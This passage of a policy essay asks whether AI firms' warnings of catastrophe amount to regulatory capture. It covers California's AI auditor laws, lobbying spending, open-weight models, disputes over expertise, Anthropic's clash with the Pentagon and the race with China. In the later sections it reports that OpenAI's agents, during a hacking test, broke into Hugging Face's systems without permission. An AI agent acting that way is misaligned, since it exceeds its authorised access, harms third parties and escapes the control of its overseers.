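SB 813 is the bill that comes closest to the critics' theory. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require audits, but that having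 one can help reduce a company's legal liability when its AI does harm. A small company may be unable to afford this protection, which a rich one can easily buy.

But the auditors must be independent. They cannot check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited system at the company within the past year. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed them up and consider stronger measures, such as placing auditors inside the companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify, so OpenAI may face stricter rules than it supported.

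The two leading laboratories also disagreed over a Massachusetts safety bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results, and let the attorney general sue. Weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. If the companies were acting as a cartel, they would presumably have endorsed the same version.

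The record therefore gives little support to the claim that companies used fear to get harsh rules passed. OpenAI has asked for regulation in general terms but preferred mild versions when actual bills appeared. This is a more ordinary kind of influence, which oil companies and banks also exert without warning of catastrophe. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and twenty days later its president signed a voluntary accord. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives in Washington that day as endorsing a federal vision that favours self-regulation. If the industry has captured regulators, it has probably done so by avoiding strict rules.

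### Money in politics

Lobbying spending doesn't rise with talk of danger either. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and about $0.7 million for Anthropic, though Meta says the least about catastrophe of the three. Much of Meta's spending went to other subjects, such as privacy and children's safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent more since.

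Campaign money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire* defends the firm's political programme as a way to "stand up for builders" against well-funded groups that protect incumbents. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's backing of the same fund, since he helps to run one of the largest incumbents.

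### Open models

The capture charge is most convincing for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and alter the model. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep on their own computers, and a free model that is nearly as good takes customers from them.

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei correctly argues that a developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, improve its safeguards or stop anyone from misusing it. Users of open models like this lack of developer control, and researchers worry about losing the Chinese models they study.

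Exempting small firms would not solve this problem. If a law required every developer of a powerful model to be able to switch it off, no developer, however small, could publish the weights of such a model. The rule would look neutral but would ban the way open-weight developers do business.

Anthropic's proposals are less strict. The company supports open models where the risks are limited, and proposes safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, tighter chip export controls, and action against companies that copy models on a large scale. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the company's worries about cybersecurity credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

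After Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. CFA Institute (2026) reports that he proposes regulating uses of AI but not research and development.

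The danger looks less invented than it did then. In summer 2026 a security firm claimed that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, equalled Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) doubted this, because GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws but gave no sign of being able to combine them into working attacks. An open model would probably be able to do that within months, and a government would need a policy for it whether or not Anthropic profits from pointing this out. GLM-5.2 also shows that the cartel Andreessen feared in 2023 had not formed by 2026.

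### Who counts as an expert

Companies could gain power even without favourable laws if the public came to believe that nobody else was competent to judge them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who used to work at Google, argues that people who hear about an almost supernatural danger feel helpless and conclude that only the people who made the technology can protect them. When a danger seems ordinary, as with a polluted well, people can turn to independent experts.

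Vallor adds in *The AI Mirror* that people who accept the comparison between minds and computers start to see themselves as faulty machines. "What do you do when you are a faulty machine?" she asks. "Look for a better one." Philip Ball quotes this in a Prospect essay, where he argues that industry optimists and pessimists are closer than they seem, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat insiders with what Ball calls "wide-eyed credulity" and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power.

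Bender's point is easy to accept when applied to a specific question. An engineer at Anthropic probably knows better than any outsider whether Claude can break into a bank, but she has no special knowledge of how the bank's customers would behave afterwards, what a court would do, or how many clerks would lose their jobs. Predicting human extinction involves all of these subjects and a lot of guessing, so training a model qualifies someone to give only part of the answer. The same limit applies to the critics, because expertise in linguistics isn't enough to determine what software can do to a computer network.

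In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked for claims to authority in what the companies publish. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words like "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and took the top 25 results for each company, up to July 2025. They coded what the companies said about safety in these 75 documents and how they said it.

The documents spread responsibility widely, across companies, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would face consequences when something went wrong. They also presented the companies as natural guardians. OpenAI's Charter says that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Taken literally, this excludes anyone who doesn't build the technology from that role. Google recommended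 self-regulation, or regulation shared with industry, for the vast majority of problems, and urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic asked for regulation as "surgical" as possible. Yet the companies compared AI to nuclear power stations and aircraft, which both have strict outside inspectors.

This is good evidence of how the companies want people to see them, but the study didn't test readers, so it can't show whether anyone does see them that way. It also had no comparison group, and a drug company's website would probably praise its own experts too. Some of the interpretation is hard to disprove. Google wrote that leaving certain decisions about AI to companies "would be undemocratic", and De and colleagues read even this as strengthening Google's authority, because it treats those decisions as exceptions. It is hard to think of anything Google could have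 written that would have counted as evidence against this interpretation.

### Outsiders who check

Outsiders know a good deal about AI, as the British tests of Mythos and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. Academic critics such as Arvind Narayanan have large audiences. The public isn't in awe of AI companies either, since most Americans distrust their leaders.

Those checks still depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. Bank inspectors don't need the bank's permission, but an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it. The public heard about the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually reported it. California's Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law on the auditors' register, said that the state "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits,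 assessments*. But her law lets companies decide whether to submit to an audit.

Vallor's worry seems exaggerated about what people believe but more accurate about who has access to the evidence. A company that alone holds the evidence has power even if the public doesn't revere it. Governments could reduce that power by requiring companies to give others access, whatever the governments themselves think about superintelligence.

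### The Pentagon

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that talk of imminent superhuman machines has made governments want them. He mainly blames independent campaigners who wanted to slow AI down. In his view, their announcements that chatbots would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He draws on an essay by Casey Mock, who faults the campaigners for expecting politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments.

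Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon, which Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. He believes the hype had made the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, more eager for the technology.

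Marcus offers no direct evidence about Hegseth's motives and says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason. Armies also want ordinary software, such as a program that sorts intelligence reports, which is useful even if it never becomes superhuman. The Pentagon was using AI to search drone footage in 2017, when few officials had heard of AGI. A large customer may also dislike a supplier that tells it what it can't do. Marcus's explanation is still plausible, because a defense secretary who believed he was buying the most important weapon in history would be less willing to let a company set conditions.

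The dispute is evidence against the idea that warnings put companies in charge, because the company that warned most lost its largest possible customer by insisting on a limit. But it also shows how much a private company can decide. Many people will be glad Amodei refused, but some of them will still dislike a system in which limits on military surveillance depend on one executive's contract. In the August argument, the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of wanting only Anthropic and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. To support this, Baker attributed a remark to Amodei that Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense".

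The US government showed its power again in June, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. British officials began to assess what losing access to American models would cost their economy, according to the Financial Times, which Kahn cites. TechCentral.ie reported that LeCun called the American ban a tool of power and predicted that it would have little effect, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. An executive who tells governments for years that his product is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon may lead them to control it in a similar way.

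### The race with China

The prospect of superintelligence also gives a reason to hurry. If the first country to build it will dominate the rest, then any rule that slows American companies helps China. Andreessen makes this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (reproduced on buchman.co.il), where he calls a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk" and concludes that big companies should build as fast as they can. Sacks says an American regulator would "handicap" the United States because China won't accept the same constraints. Anthropic instead responds to this rivalry by asking for tighter controls on chips.

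The argument for racing China works only if the machine is powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries and obedient enough to serve the one that builds it. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that it would obey. If they are right, the country that wins the race will be the first to face the catastrophe. Altman, Amodei and others have warned about this danger, so an executive who cites China as a reason to go faster ought to explain why his own country's machine would obey.

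The rivalry between the United States and China is real even without superintelligence, though. AI that merely finds software flaws faster than people can is valuable to any army or spy agency, and no government would want a rival to have it alone. Marcus thinks the race is overplayed because both countries will have their own language models whatever happens. That would make a decisive victory unlikely, but a lead of a few months could still matter in a conflict. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

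### The ideology behind AGI

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI itself. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they traced that goal to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope technology will greatly enhance humans or let their descendants spread through space, and several give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that this outlook descends from twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed intelligence, and that the AGI movement has kept some of its prejudices. They say the companies use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to centralise power and evade accountability.

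Many people in the field dispute that history. Some of the seven movements have little to do with one another, and effective altruists include both people who work at AI companies and people who want to shut down those companies' projects. Hinton reached his view after a career in neural networks, with no obvious influence from cosmism. Even if the history is accurate, rejecting the forecast of superhuman AI because eugenicists admired intelligence would be the genetic fallacy.

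But the history helps explain why so many founders wanted this particular machine before anybody could sell it. It may also explain why they talk more often about humanity as a whole than about particular groups of people.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't rely on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what traffic it has to carry. Nobody can thoroughly test a system meant to do anything, because nobody can list everything it should do. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. The best reply is that testers can look for particular dangerous abilities, as the British institute did with hacking, but such tests catch only the dangers somebody thought of. OpenAI was running such a test of its agents' hacking skills when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

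### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most developed alternative to the creator framing in April 2025. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing a new method from making useful products and from the slow process of getting people and organisations to change how they work. A hospital can buy an excellent diagnostic program in an afternoon but need years to test it, train staff and settle who is liable.

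They also distinguish intelligence from power. A program may know more law than any lawyer, but it can't empty a client's bank account unless somebody gives it access. They therefore expect much human work to consist of supervising AI and deciding what it may do, and they think ordinary methods such as permissions, audits and monitoring can do much to control it.

Policy advice under the two framings differs most over who should have the technology. If one stolen or uncontrolled model could end civilisation, it makes sense to let only a few well-guarded companies build such models, under licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call this policy nonproliferation, and think it would concentrate power in those companies and leave society depending on a few points of failure. They instead recommend resilience, which means strengthening the defences around AI, such as secure software, competent regulators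 and open competition, so that society can absorb mistakes. This policy would give better tools to bad actors, but also to everybody who defends against them.

The companies' defenders can reply that some mistakes would leave no one alive to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that catastrophic risks are possible, but they object to policies that would do serious harm if the forecasts of catastrophe proved wrong. Supporters of licensing worry instead that society will prepare for AI as if it were like electricity and turn out to be wrong. Each side considers the other's policy reckless. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several people who expect superintelligence soon, and all of them supported transparency, audits and governments that understand what the companies are doing.

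The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for the idea that AI has only the power people give it, because OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and missed several warnings, failures of a kind that engineers and regulators already know how to handle in other industries. That answer will be less convincing if agents start breaking out of tests that competent people have set up carefully.
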